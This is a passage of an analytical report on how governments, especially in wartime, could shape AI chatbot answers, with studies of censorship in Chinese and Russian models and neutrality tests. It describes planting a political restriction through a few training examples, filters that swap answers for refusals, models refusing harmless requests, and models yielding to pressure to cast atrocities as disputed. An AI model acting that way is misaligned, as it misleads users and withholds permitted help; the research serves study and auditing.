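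An American government would have to stretch one of these powers to carry out demand B by commandeering. It could argue that a public chatbot is a service that the president may allocate "upon such conditions" as he chooses, and that one condition is giving the official casualty figure. Nothing in the history of the Defense Production Act supports using it this way. The allocation power exists to direct scarce goods to the military, and showing civilians a casualty figure does not supply the military with anything.

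Control over military supply could still indirectly affect the answers the public gets. Training a large model is expensive, so a company might build one model for both military and civilian use. If it removed refusals to satisfy the army, the public version might refuse less too.

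## How a state rule is built into a model

A government order, whether a decree or a telephone call, changes a chatbot's answers only after an engineer acts on it. The engineer can change the text the model learns from, its post-training, the system prompt, the filters around the model, or the list of websites the chatbot searches. China already has peacetime rules for most of these. Researchers have measured how Chinese and Russian models behave, but they cannot see the instructions the companies followed.

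### Five places for a rule

Ball and Hackemann rate three stages of control by how much access and computing power a censor would need, and by how deep a change goes. The table follows their ratings but lists the system prompt and the filters separately, though they rate the two together. They don't rate web search, so the last row is an inference.

| Where the rule goes | Access needed | Computing cost | Ease of change | Depth |
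|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | The whole pre-training process | Very high | Moderate to difficult | Fundamental |
| Post-training | The model's weights | Moderate to high | Moderate | Persistent, though further training can remove it |
| System prompt | The running service | Negligible | Easy | Superficial |
| Filters | The running service | Moderate | Easy once built | Superficial |
| Search sources | The search software | Negligible | Easy | Superficial |

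Keyword lists and blocked websites can remove many accounts of a named event from the training text. Removing a viewpoint is harder, because the developer needs a classifier, a program trained to recognise it. Either way, the developer has to train the model again from scratch, which few organisations can afford. A wartime government would gain little from filtering at first, since the current model's training text predates the war. Filtering would matter for the next model, which would be trained on whatever text about the war the filter let through.

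Post-training is a cheaper way to build in a state rule. A developer can pick raters who share the government's view and tell them which answers to prefer. If it trains the model on written principles instead, it can rewrite one of them.

Very few training examples may be enough to build a state rule into a model. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a few questions about Taiwan, with stock answers that repeated Beijing's position, to 1,000 training examples meant to improve a small open-weight model's reasoning. After 10 added examples, the model gave restricted answers to 82% of new questions about Taiwan. After 30, it did so for 191 out of 200. Its scores on mathematics and science tests changed little, but the restriction spread to other Chinese political topics that the added examples had not covered. A leading chatbot might need more examples. Still, the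 result suggests that checking what else the training has changed takes more work than writing the examples.

A system prompt needs no training. It leaves the model's knowledge in place, so an unexpectedly worded question may still get the old answer. Filters also leave the model unchanged, and users sometimes see them working. Ball and Hackemann cite Financial Times journalists who watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, probably because a filter had caught the text.

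A government could supply a list of the only sites that a chatbot may search, instead of a list of sites to block, as in India's method. This would resemble Russia's instruction to the press to use official sources. The model could then report its search results accurately and still give only the ministry's account. The company could undo the rule just by deleting the list.

### The first weeks of a war

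If a government issued two demands to an AI company, the company could probably change the system prompt and the search list the same day. A filter for questions about missile strikes might take several days, because the company has to collect examples and check how many harmless questions the filter blocks. Post-training could follow within weeks. Filtering the training text would have to wait for the next model.

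A government in a hurry would therefore start with the running service. But other firms build products on the same model and write their own system prompts, so a rule in the company's own prompt would not reach those products. That would give the government a reason to ask later for post-training, which would put the rule in the weights those products use.

The 2025 changes to Grok are the best public example of a quick change going wrong. Ball and Hackemann write that new wording in its system prompt apparently caused the shift in its answers. Besides giving antisemitic replies, the chatbot questioned the Holocaust death toll and promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Their account relies on press reports and says only that the tone changed quickly, without giving a timetable.

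A prompt instruction to be "politically incorrect" applies to every conversation, and the model has to interpret it in each one. A wartime instruction might be just as vague. A model instructed not to damage morale might refuse to explain to a soldier's widow how to appeal a pension decision. Engineers could test for such failures, but a government that wanted the rule in place the same day would leave them little time.

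### China's peacetime rules

China regulates chatbot answers under ordinary law, without declaring an emergency. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), the measures require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before it opens to the public. The CAC counted 238 such filings in 2024.

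The Measures also cover training data. The legal scholar Ge Chen concludes that developers must in effect leave out whatever the Communist Party considers politically sensitive (cited in Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2025, *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*).

The regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether a model gives "safe" answers, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline. About half of the prompts it must decline concern political ideology and criticism of the Party. These figures are second-hand, since Ball and Hackemann take them from a 2024 analysis.

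A national standard in force since 1 November 2025 gives firmer numbers. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets requirements at nearly every stage:

- Training text: a developer must sample each source and reject it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".
- The model itself: at least 90% of sampled answers must avoid 31 listed risks, which range from incitement to subvert state power to breach of privacy. This applies to the model's raw answers, before any filter.
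- Tests: the developer needs at least 2,000 general questions, 500 that the model must refuse and 500 that it must not refuse, and has to update them monthly.
- Filters: the keyword library must hold at least 10,000 entries, with updates at least weekly.
- Models on phones and other devices: the software must check answers against keyword lists and fetch new lists when the device goes online.

The Chinese standard's minimum of 2,000 test questions is far below the reported 20,000, and the regulator may ask for more than the written minimum. The question counts appear in an appendix of reference methods. The standard's American translators think it is unclear whether China can enforce the stricter parts while its companies compete so hard and release models so fast.

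The 500 questions that a model must not refuse include some about China's political system, image, history and heroic martyrs. A developer therefore can't pass by making the model decline all political questions. The model has to give acceptable answers, so developers probably have a reason to train it to give stock replies.

The CAC also checks services after release, and it can fine companies or shut them down. Between April and July 2025 it ran a campaign against "abuse" of AI. It reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content.

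This system could adapt to a war without any new law. If companies already update their keyword lists every week, a regulator could ask them to add the name of a bombed port or a sunk ship to the next update.

### What China's mobilisation law adds

China's National Defense Mobilization Law, which dates from 2010, grants emergency powers. The legislature approved a revision on 28 August 2026 that took effect on 1 October, according to Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*. The government may now invoke the law in response to a "direct threat" to sovereignty, territorial integrity, security or development interests. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks this could cover situations short of war.

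The most detailed description of the new technology provisions concerns the draft of April 2026, and the final text may differ. Hoffman, in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, picks out three changes that could affect an AI company:

- Article 70 requires the authorities, once they have declared mobilisation, to release authoritative information and manage all communications platforms.
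- Article 71 adds wireless communications to the sectors that the state may control in wartime.
- Articles 45 and 47 extend stockpiling and priority supply to data and software.

Article 9 of the draft *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026) requires organisations to carry out the mobilisation tasks that the law sets for them. The final law also strengthens the government's power to take private property, and some experts think it could apply to foreign firms in China. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources* says the law also makes people liable for spreading information that the authorities consider false.

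The law's effects on the four demands are inferred here. The law would add little to demand A, because peacetime rules already let the regulator require refusals. It would add more to demand B, because an authority that releases authoritative information and manages the platforms could order a chatbot to carry that information, if a chatbot counts as a communications platform, which is not certain. The priority-supply provisions would support demand C, much as the Defense Production Act might in the United States.

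The revision limits special measures to those that are necessary, reasonable and timely, according to the intelligence firm Datenna (2026). But a company that thought an order unreasonable would have to persuade courts that are not meaningfully independent of the Party.

### How often Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five from the United States, some released in 2023 and some in 2025. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing on events that censors had removed from social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked each model every question 100 times.

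When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

DeepSeek refused less than Baichuan but gave completely inaccurate answers to about 22% of the questions, against roughly 8% for Baichuan and 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Any model can make such a mistake by accident, so DeepSeek's higher rate of inaccurate answers is stronger evidence than any single error.

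Some restrictions also blocked harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

### The same request about another country

To check whether a high refusal rate just meant that a model was cautious about everything, Liu and colleagues wrote requests that were identical except for the place. A request to help organise a petition about a tax reform, for example, named cities in China, in a foreign democracy or in an invented country. They also varied whether the request supported or opposed the government, and whether it involved organising other people or writing something alone. Across 18 policy topics, this produced 216 political requests, which they gave to each of ten models along with 12 unpolitical ones for comparison.

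| Developer group | Refused, about China | Refused, about a foreign country | Refused, about an invented country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The gap of 62 percentage points between China and a foreign country is hard to explain by general caution, because only the country in the request changed. The Chinese model Kimi gave a practical plan for a lawful petition in Canada, but when the cities were Chinese, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

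The Chinese models' refusals depended more on whether a request involved organising others than on whether it opposed the government. The models refused 59.7% of requests to organise others and 32.6% of requests to write or research alone, a gap of 27 points. Opposing the government raised refusals by 15 points. Even when the activity was lawful and supported the government, they refused 53.7% of requests if it involved a crowd and 23.6% if it did not. If a wartime government imposed similar rules, chatbots might refuse to help its own supporters organise a patriotic rally.

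This pattern matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors often left criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together. The models were less selective, refusing 42% of requests that criticised the government and involved no organising. Three of the four could evidently tell the difference, since they labelled solitary criticism correctly 95% of the time when Liu and colleagues asked them only to classify requests. A developer may find it safer to refuse both kinds of request.

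The restriction took a different form in Chinese than in English. Deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese, against 2% in English. The gap in open refusals between requests about China and requests about foreign countries was smaller in Chinese, at about 20 points, but it widened when the researchers counted deflections as failures to help. A regulator or journalist who counted only refusals would miss much of the restriction in the language most Chinese users speak.

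### Russian models and silent omissions

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, two of them Russian. The request was "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. About 3.3% of the 156,486 answers analysed were refusals.

The Russian models, Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT, had very high refusal rates in Russian and refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. Both sometimes gave the same prewritten text in response to questions about different people, which suggests a filter outside the model. When asked about Hunter Biden, for example, YandexGPT said that many websites covered the topic and linked to a search page.

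To detect omissions, the researchers had another model check whether each answer mentioned a person's crimes, effect on human rights or contribution to development goals. They counted an omission when a model left out an accusation or achievement that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan refused few questions about Chinese figures but omitted a lot, and its biographies gave readers no sign that anything was missing.

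The omission measure has weaknesses because short answers leave out more, regardless of why they are short, and most of the models that set the standard were Western. Agreement on crimes reached 80% for only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures, so the measure is least reliable for the people a Chinese censor would care about most.

Russia's 2022 law against "fakes" about the armed forces is a plausible cause of the Russian refusals, but the researchers did not test this. They asked about people, not the war, and did not compare models from before and after the law. A Russian company would have good reason to be careful, because a chatbot that repeated a foreign report about shelled apartments would be producing, under the company's name, what the regulator calls a fake.

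The law presumably creates a similar problem for image generators. A newspaper can check a photograph against the official account, but an image generator invents its pictures. A user could ask for a Russian tank beside a burning school and circulate the result as evidence. The simplest precaution would be to refuse any request that combines the army with damage or casualties, but that would also block an illustrator working on a novel about the war. Developers in any country might refuse some of these requests to prevent deception, so a refusal alone would not show that the law was responsible.

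### Law, training text or company caution

State rules may explain these results, but so may the training text. Chinese websites contain little about censored events, so a model trained on them may have less information about those events. A company may also be cautious for commercial reasons, or avoid sensitive subjects before anyone tells it to.

Pan and Xu tested the training-text explanation by asking the same questions in English. Models refused somewhat more in Chinese, as this explanation predicts, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive topics, on which Chinese search engines return information freely. This counts against a purely technical or commercial cause.

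The version of ChatGLM tested was released before the 2023 Measures took effect, and it refused far less than the later Chinese models. This hints that the law increased refusals, but ChatGLM's university background could also explain the difference, and one model is too few to tell.

The choice of models also affects comparisons between countries. Liu and colleagues first asked whether Chinese models were especially strict about politics compared with other harmful requests. They estimated an extra gap of 18.4 points, but randomly dividing the eight models into two groups would have produced a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The gap disappeared when they left out two permissive American models. The within-model tests are much stronger evidence because they compare each model with itself.

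Even those tests show what a model reacts to, but not why. A model that treats Chinese petitions as sensitive could have learned to do so from a government test bank, its training text, or a cautious engineer's examples. The law may also lead a company that fears being shut down to make its model refuse more than the rule requires, in which case the extra refusals are both the company's choice and a consequence of the law.

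Chinese companies under the same law also behave differently. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) found a division between Chinese models aimed at international users and those aimed at domestic ones. A company's market, as well as state requirements, therefore seems to affect how its model describes political figures.

Company records would reveal more about how a state rule was built into a model than further questioning of the model could. Someone with access to the training examples and filters could see which of them restrict an answer, and letters from the regulator could show why the company added them. Without such records, the best outside evidence would come from testing one model repeatedly and comparing the date its answers changed with the date of a new rule.

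### Restrictions that travel with the weights

DeepSeek's R1 has a restriction built into its weights. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 refused or answered with a stock reply, after removing any that other developers' models also treated as harmful. R1 still did this when users ran it on their own computers, without DeepSeek's system prompt and filters.

Only 2.7% of R1's responses to these prompts were open refusals, and the rest were stock answers favourable to China. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped that step for these prompts. When the researchers translated the prompts, the restriction appeared in nearly 100% of cases in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. These figures do not measure how often ordinary users meet the restriction, because the researchers chose the prompts because they triggered it. Naseh and colleagues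 call the behaviour censorship, but it fits the narrower definition only if a state rule caused it.

Some models derived from a restricted model don't inherit its restrictions. DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained on R1's answers, a method called distillation. They showed the restriction on no more than 0.3% of the same prompts, probably because the training examples contained little politics. The Taiwan experiment shows that a developer could deliberately pass on a restriction with a handful of examples. The American company Perplexity trained the restriction out of its own version of R1.

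A company that builds a product on restricted weights may not know what restrictions came with them. Its users may know even less, since the product carries a different name. Ball and Hackemann warn that a developer that wants access to a large market with strict rules may apply those rules to everyone, because separate versions cost money.

A wartime rule in published weights would spread abroad in the same way. Suppose the company uses post-training to make its model give the ministry's figure of 1,200 dead, then releases the weights. A travel firm or school using the model in a neutral country could pass that figure to its users without knowing where it came from. The government would also lose control of the message. If the ministry later announced 2,000 dead, the company could update its own chatbot, but copies already in use would keep giving the old number unless they could look up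 a newer one.

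## Neutrality in answers about war

A chatbot's answers about a war are neutral if it applies the same standard to each party when two questions differ only in which party they name. Outsiders can measure this without seeing the company's training examples or its letters from the government, by writing pairs of questions that differ in one detail and comparing the answers. Liu and colleagues used this method when they changed the city in a petition from a Chinese one to a foreign one. The method also works when the questions differ only in the army they name or the language they are written in.

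### Swapping the aggressor and the target

For *Poli-Bias* (2026), Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues wrote 61 scenarios in which one country commits aggression, genocide or another serious violation of international law against a second country. Each scenario had two versions, with the aggressor and target swapped. The events were fictional, set in the future in places with generic names. Seven open-weight models had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the aggressor or defend the target.

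Another AI model scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for differences in wording, severity, argument, legal standards and blame. Two long answers always differ a little, so the researchers also ran the scenarios with invented countries and with pairs such as France and Germany as controls. For all seven models, answers differed more for countries in conflict or tension than for the controls, by between 0.50 points (Gemma-4-31B) and 2.11 points (Qwen3.5-122B). Among the conflicts, China–Taiwan (5.33), Russia–Ukraine (5.24), Israel–Palestine (4.85) and Iran–Israel (4.56) had the highest average scores, and Ethiopia–Eritrea (2.89) had the lowest.

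Some of the unevenness came from models that engaged with only one version. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario's premise for just one of the two countries in 22.3% of the conflict and tension pairs. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score, partly because it often refused both versions. A model that refused every question about war would therefore look neutral on this test, even though it would be useless.

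The method can't fully separate prejudice from background knowledge. A model may have learned that one country is more likely than another to blockade a port, and so find one version less plausible. Abboud and colleagues also tested only in English.

### A worked example with two languages

In a hypothetical example, country A is at war with country B, and A's government orders a chatbot company to refuse requests to summarise reports of civilians killed by A's army. Testers write 200 such requests, each in two versions, one naming A's army and one naming B's. They ask both versions in each country's language, before and after the order.

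| Language | Time | Refused, about A's army | Refused, about B's army | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | Before the order | 12% | 8% | 4 points |
| A's | After the order | 46% | 9% | 37 points |
| B's | Before the order | 9% | 11% | −2 points |
| B's | After the order | 21% | 10% | 11 points |

The best estimate of the order's effect is the change in the gap. In A's language the gap grew by 33 points, from 4 to 37, and in B's it grew by 13. A tester with only the later figures would attribute all 37 points in A's language to the order, including the 4 that predated it.

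Replies also vary by chance. With 200 requests per percentage, the margin of error on these changes is about ten points. The change in A's language is too large to be chance, but the change in B's could be as small as four points. The company might also have updated its model for some other reason in the same week. To check that, the testers could make the same requests about two countries in an unrelated war and see whether the refusals changed there too.

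Counting refusals would miss demand B, because a chatbot that gives the ministry's figure of 1,200 dead has answered the question. Testers would have to compare what the answers contain. Counting refusals would also miss an order to refuse questions about both armies, since the gap in refusals between the two would stay near zero while the public got no answers about either.

### State media in the training text

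An AI model's answers can lean towards a government that has never contacted the company that made it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State media control influences large language models* that governments already influence models through the news media they control, because that news ends up in the training text. The *Nature* article combines six studies, five of them about China.

In the first, the researchers searched a public training dataset for long stretches of wording that matched about 730,000 articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language portion and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24% for some terms. Only 12% of the matched documents came from known government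 or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would still collect most of the material.

AI companies don't publish their training text, so the second study tested commercial models directly. The researchers gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, at least as high a share as for phrases typical of the general Chinese web. This is good evidence that the material was in their training text.

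The third study tested whether such text changes answers by further training a small open-weight model, Llama 2 13b, on Chinese documents. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web pages and state-controlled news that the government had not scripted had weaker effects. This comparison is important because Chinese text might favour China for reasons unrelated to the state. The experiment probably overstates the effect, since text added at the end of training influences a model more than the same text mixed in from the start.

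In the fourth study, nine research assistants read pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, one to a question asked in Chinese and one to the same question in English. Without knowing which was which, they picked the answer to the Chinese question as friendlier to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they did so about half the time, as expected by chance. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real users had asked.

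The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The researchers asked commercial models about each country's politics in the country's language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government. In countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the local language were slightly more critical.

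A correlation across countries can't prove the cause, since countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study's results could have other explanations, and they rest their case on all six studies together. That seems fair, because the Chinese studies provide the mechanism missing from the cross-country comparison. The age of the models isn't a serious objection either, because one of the researchers, Messing (2026), repeated the original 2023 and 2024 tests on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries.

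*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article the researchers themselves wrote for Good Authority, reports no evidence that governments meant to influence models in the past. A wartime government could still influence them unintentionally. Russia's 2022 instruction to use only official sources was aimed at journalists, but the articles they wrote under it are now part of the Russian-language web. This suggests that a foreign company training a model on that text may end up with Russian answers that lean towards Moscow, even if it has never received a letter from Roskomnadzor.

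### Ten models and ten governments

The Oversight Board tested a different kind of swap in March 2026 and published the results in July. It asked for the same flyers, poems and opinions about authorities in ten places. Five of them enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, have no such laws or do not enforce them. In each place the requests concerned a named leader, a public office, an institution and the government in general. The averages of 14% and 34% refusals for flyers and poems conceal very large differences between models:

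| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Google made both the most even model in the table and one of the least even, so a company's general policy can't explain everything. Local law can't either, since Taiwan protects free speech well but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places.

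The models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both permissive and restrictive governments. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. Among the answers that there were no good reasons to protest, 57% of those about restrictive governments included reasoning about risk, compared with 12% of those about permissive ones. Many of the answers about restrictive governments were therefore advice about personal safety rather than approval, although the user had asked whether the government deserved protest.

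An AI model's opinions of different governments can fairly differ, because the governments behave differently. Refusing requests about some governments more often than others is harder to defend, since the user wants the same flyer in each case.

The Oversight Board warns that the reason a model gives for refusing, such as a general policy on named leaders, does not reliably explain the refusal. Gemini 3 Pro's answer to a user in Australia cited Thailand's law against insulting the king. When the stated reason is a general rule, testers can change the name and see whether the model still applies the rule.

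### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) is the widest comparison by language of answers about the war in Ukraine. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated their agreement with ten pairs of statements, each pairing a pro-Russian statement with a pro-Ukrainian one, in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (entirely pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (entirely pro-Russian), the average favoured Ukraine in every language, including Ukrainian (−70.5) and Russian (−45.0). Countries whose languages drew relatively pro-Russian answers also tended to view Russia more favourably and to give Ukraine less aid.

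Chupilkin suggests that each side's propaganda may have entered the training text, but did not trace the pattern to that source. The model's weaker grasp of some languages may explain part of the pattern. The score closest to zero was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with little text online, and a model may give a middling rating to a statement it only partly understands. Software also made and checked the translations, so they may contain errors. Neither problem is likely to explain much of the gap between Russian and Ukrainian, since both languages have plenty of text.

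Samokhodskyi (2026), in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, asked six chatbots seven questions about documented events, including whether Ukraine had staged the massacre at Bucha. The four Western chatbots answered 86% to 95% of them correctly. Yandex's Alice repeated Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and refused 86% of the questions in English. Samokhodskyi filmed it writing a truthful answer about Bucha and then replacing it with a refusal, much as the Chinese model Yi-large did with an answer about Xi Jinping. DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian but used Kremlin terms in 29% of its Russian answers. These percentages are less precise than they look because, with seven questions, 86% is six answers and 29% is two.

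A model's country of origin is a poor guide to its answers. *Friend or Foe* (2026) compared open-weight models trained further from the same base model, including one Ukrainian and one Russian. The Ukrainian model, Lapa, supported the factual position on Russian disinformation less than the average model did, and the Russian model supported it more than average. The difference was largest when the questions were in Russian. In July 2026, Russia Matters asked several chatbots who was winning the war. Russia's Alice called it a stalemate, while a Ukrainian model said Russia had the advantage.

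The best-known result on Gaza comes from an older model, GPT-3.5. When researchers asked it how many people had died in particular air strikes, its estimates were 34% lower in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked, Language Magazine reports. The University of Zurich notes that ChatGPT gave higher civilian death counts in Arabic than in Hebrew. *Analysing LLM Persona Generation and Fairness Interpretation in Polarised Geopolitical Contexts* (2026) found that two models more often made Palestinian personas scavengers or water carriers when the prompt mentioned war. The number of poor Palestinian personas also rose, while the number of middle-class Israeli personas held steady or rose in most cases. A matched test counts this difference as unequal treatment, though some of it may be accurate, because the war has damaged livelihoods far more in Gaza than in Israel.

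Tests on the 2026 war with Iran suggest a more basic problem, that chatbots may not know what has happened. ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, found that chatbots' Persian answers were vaguer than their English ones and sometimes showed no awareness of the war. *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, by the Persian fact-checkers Factnameh, describes Grok giving inconsistent answers in Persian and English to users who wanted to verify war footage. The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation* reports that Mistral's chatbot repeated false claims about the war in 50% of English tests and 56.6% of French ones. Some of those tests deliberately asked it to spread the claims, so the rates are probably lower for ordinary users.

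### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

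Supporters argue that a buyer may specify what it buys, and that a government should not pay for a tool that bends facts to suit an ideology. They can point to 2024, when Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones. The order cites similar cases, in which a model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. It also says that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. A company can satisfy much of the order through disclosure, such as publishing its system prompt.

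Critics object that the order takes a side. Its one named example of ideological dogma is "diversity, equity and inclusion", policies the administration opposes. They also expect companies to adjust the model they sell to everyone, and they doubt that officials can judge neutrality fairly when the answers concern their own government. The Missouri attorney general's letter to OpenAI about a ranking of presidents shows how officials might make such judgments.

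The critics' second objection would be stronger in a war, although the order is not an emergency power. Suppose a federal agency had asked a model in March 2026 who hit the girls' school in Minab, while the Pentagon still disputed reports that blamed an American missile. The order's wording supports an answer that gives the evidence and says it is contested. But the agency judging the answer would be part of a government fighting in that war, and a cautious vendor might prefer a model that waited for the Pentagon's conclusion before answering.

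People other than officials also have a stake in how neutrality is defined. Buyl and colleagues point out that a developer's region affects its training text, the languages it supports and its moderation rules. An answer that sounds neutral in California may sound partisan in Delhi, and there is no agreed midpoint between the two.

### Aggressor and victim

A model can judge both sides of a war by the same standard and still reach different verdicts on them, as a court does. Samokhodskyi writes that models should stay neutral on tax or immigration, but not on who the aggressor is in Ukraine, because courts and investigators have established that it is Russia. He argues that a chatbot creates doubt where the evidence is clear when it says that the answer "depends on one's perspective". He found that the Western chatbots gave such answers in 5% to 19% of cases.

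Users can bring about the same failure by asking for balance. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse* (2026) tested models with requests about documented atrocities that included phrases such as "give me both sides". In one request, the user wanted to remove the word "genocide" from the opening of a summary about Srebrenica and present the matter as an open question. Most model set-ups had failed 13% to 20% of the time without this pressure, but with it the five worst failed 87% to 100% of the time.

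Accuracy therefore needs a separate test that compares answers with the evidence. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes one that the broadcaster ran in English with the monitoring company NewsGuard. In July, they asked six chatbots 30 questions based on false Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims. The chatbots corrected the claim about three-quarters of the time, and failed to challenge it less often than search engines did. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six replied that Ukraine hadn't bombed it.

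A chatbot can pass an accuracy test and still not be neutral. It could describe every strike by the enemy correctly and leave out every strike by its own government, and a fact-checker would find no false sentence. Asking matched questions about both sides would expose the omission, but only the accuracy test would catch a chatbot that answered "both sides dispute this" about every atrocity.

The argument that facts aren't perspectives is risky in wartime because a ministry can use it too. Roskomnadzor justified its official-sources rule as a way to ensure reliable information. The two uses differ in who established the fact and whether anyone else can check it. The attribution of responsibility for Bucha is based on evidence that independent investigators have examined, while the figure of 1,200 dead in demand B is based on the word of a government that benefits from a low number.

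Early in a war, a chatbot may have no independent findings to rely on, but it can still treat both sides' claims even-handedly. If it attributes the enemy's casualty figures to the enemy's ministry and mentions that outside counts are higher, it should do the same for its own side's figures. An order to state only the home ministry's figure as fact would fail that standard, even if the figure later turned out to be right.

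## Public trust under wartime information control

When a government controls what people hear about a war, they may stop believing what it tells them, even the parts that are true. Ukraine is a good place to look for this effect because pollsters have asked about its joint television broadcast since the spring of 2022.

### Ukraine's joint television broadcast

The day after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's culture ministry announced United News, a round-the-clock programme that competing channels would make together and show at the same time. Four channels began it and three more joined a day later, according to *Efforts to counteract information aggression* (Richter, 2022). On 19 March President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree merging all general-interest national channels into this platform for as long as martial law lasts. The decree's stated aims were to counter Russian disinformation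 and to ensure "a unified information policy". Another decree commandeered a private company that served four national digital networks, placing it under a state transmission company.

Most of the channels had belonged to rival business magnates. *Has Ukraine's News Telethon Impacted Media Freedom?* explains that each participant filled a six-hour slot. Parliament's own channel and the public broadcaster, Suspilne, also took part. Channel 5 and Pryamyi, both close to former president Petro Poroshenko, did not take part, and neither did Espreso. On 4 April the state company switched these three off the terrestrial network, and they lost about 40% of their audience, though viewers could still watch them by satellite or online. Officials said they were carrying out the unified information policy and that the three still had access to the joint broadcast. Ten days later parliament called for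 a strong response whenever pro-Ukrainian channels were switched off.

Dutsyk and Umland (2025) write in *Between Freedom and Censorship* that the public and most journalists welcomed the joint broadcast at first, and that it helped to hold society together in the first months. Two series of polls have tracked trust in the broadcast since then. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) surveys people by calling random mobile numbers. Suspilne commissions an online survey of people aged 18 to 70, *Барометр довіри до новин* (2026) ("Barometer of Trust in News"), which asks about trust in the broadcast only among those who have heard of it.

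| Date | Survey | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | KIIS | 69% | 12% |
| July 2022 | Suspilne | 70% | 14% |
| November 2023 | Suspilne | 55% | 28% |
| December 2023 | KIIS | 43% | 38% |
| February 2024 | KIIS | 36% | 47% |
| May 2024 | Suspilne | 40% | 42% |
| November 2025 | Suspilne | 38% | 44% |
| June 2026 | Suspilne | 32% | 52% |

The KIIS figures come from Ukrainian News Agency's *Only every third Ukrainian trusts United News telethon* (2024) and two reports by the news agency UNN, *The level of trust of Ukrainians in the telethon "United News"* and *The level of distrust of Ukrainians to the telethon* (2024). The two series differ in level but move in the same direction. Suspilne left the joint broadcast in May 2024 and now competes with it, so it has an interest in the result. Suspilne also changed pollsters in 2026, which could explain part of the latest fall.

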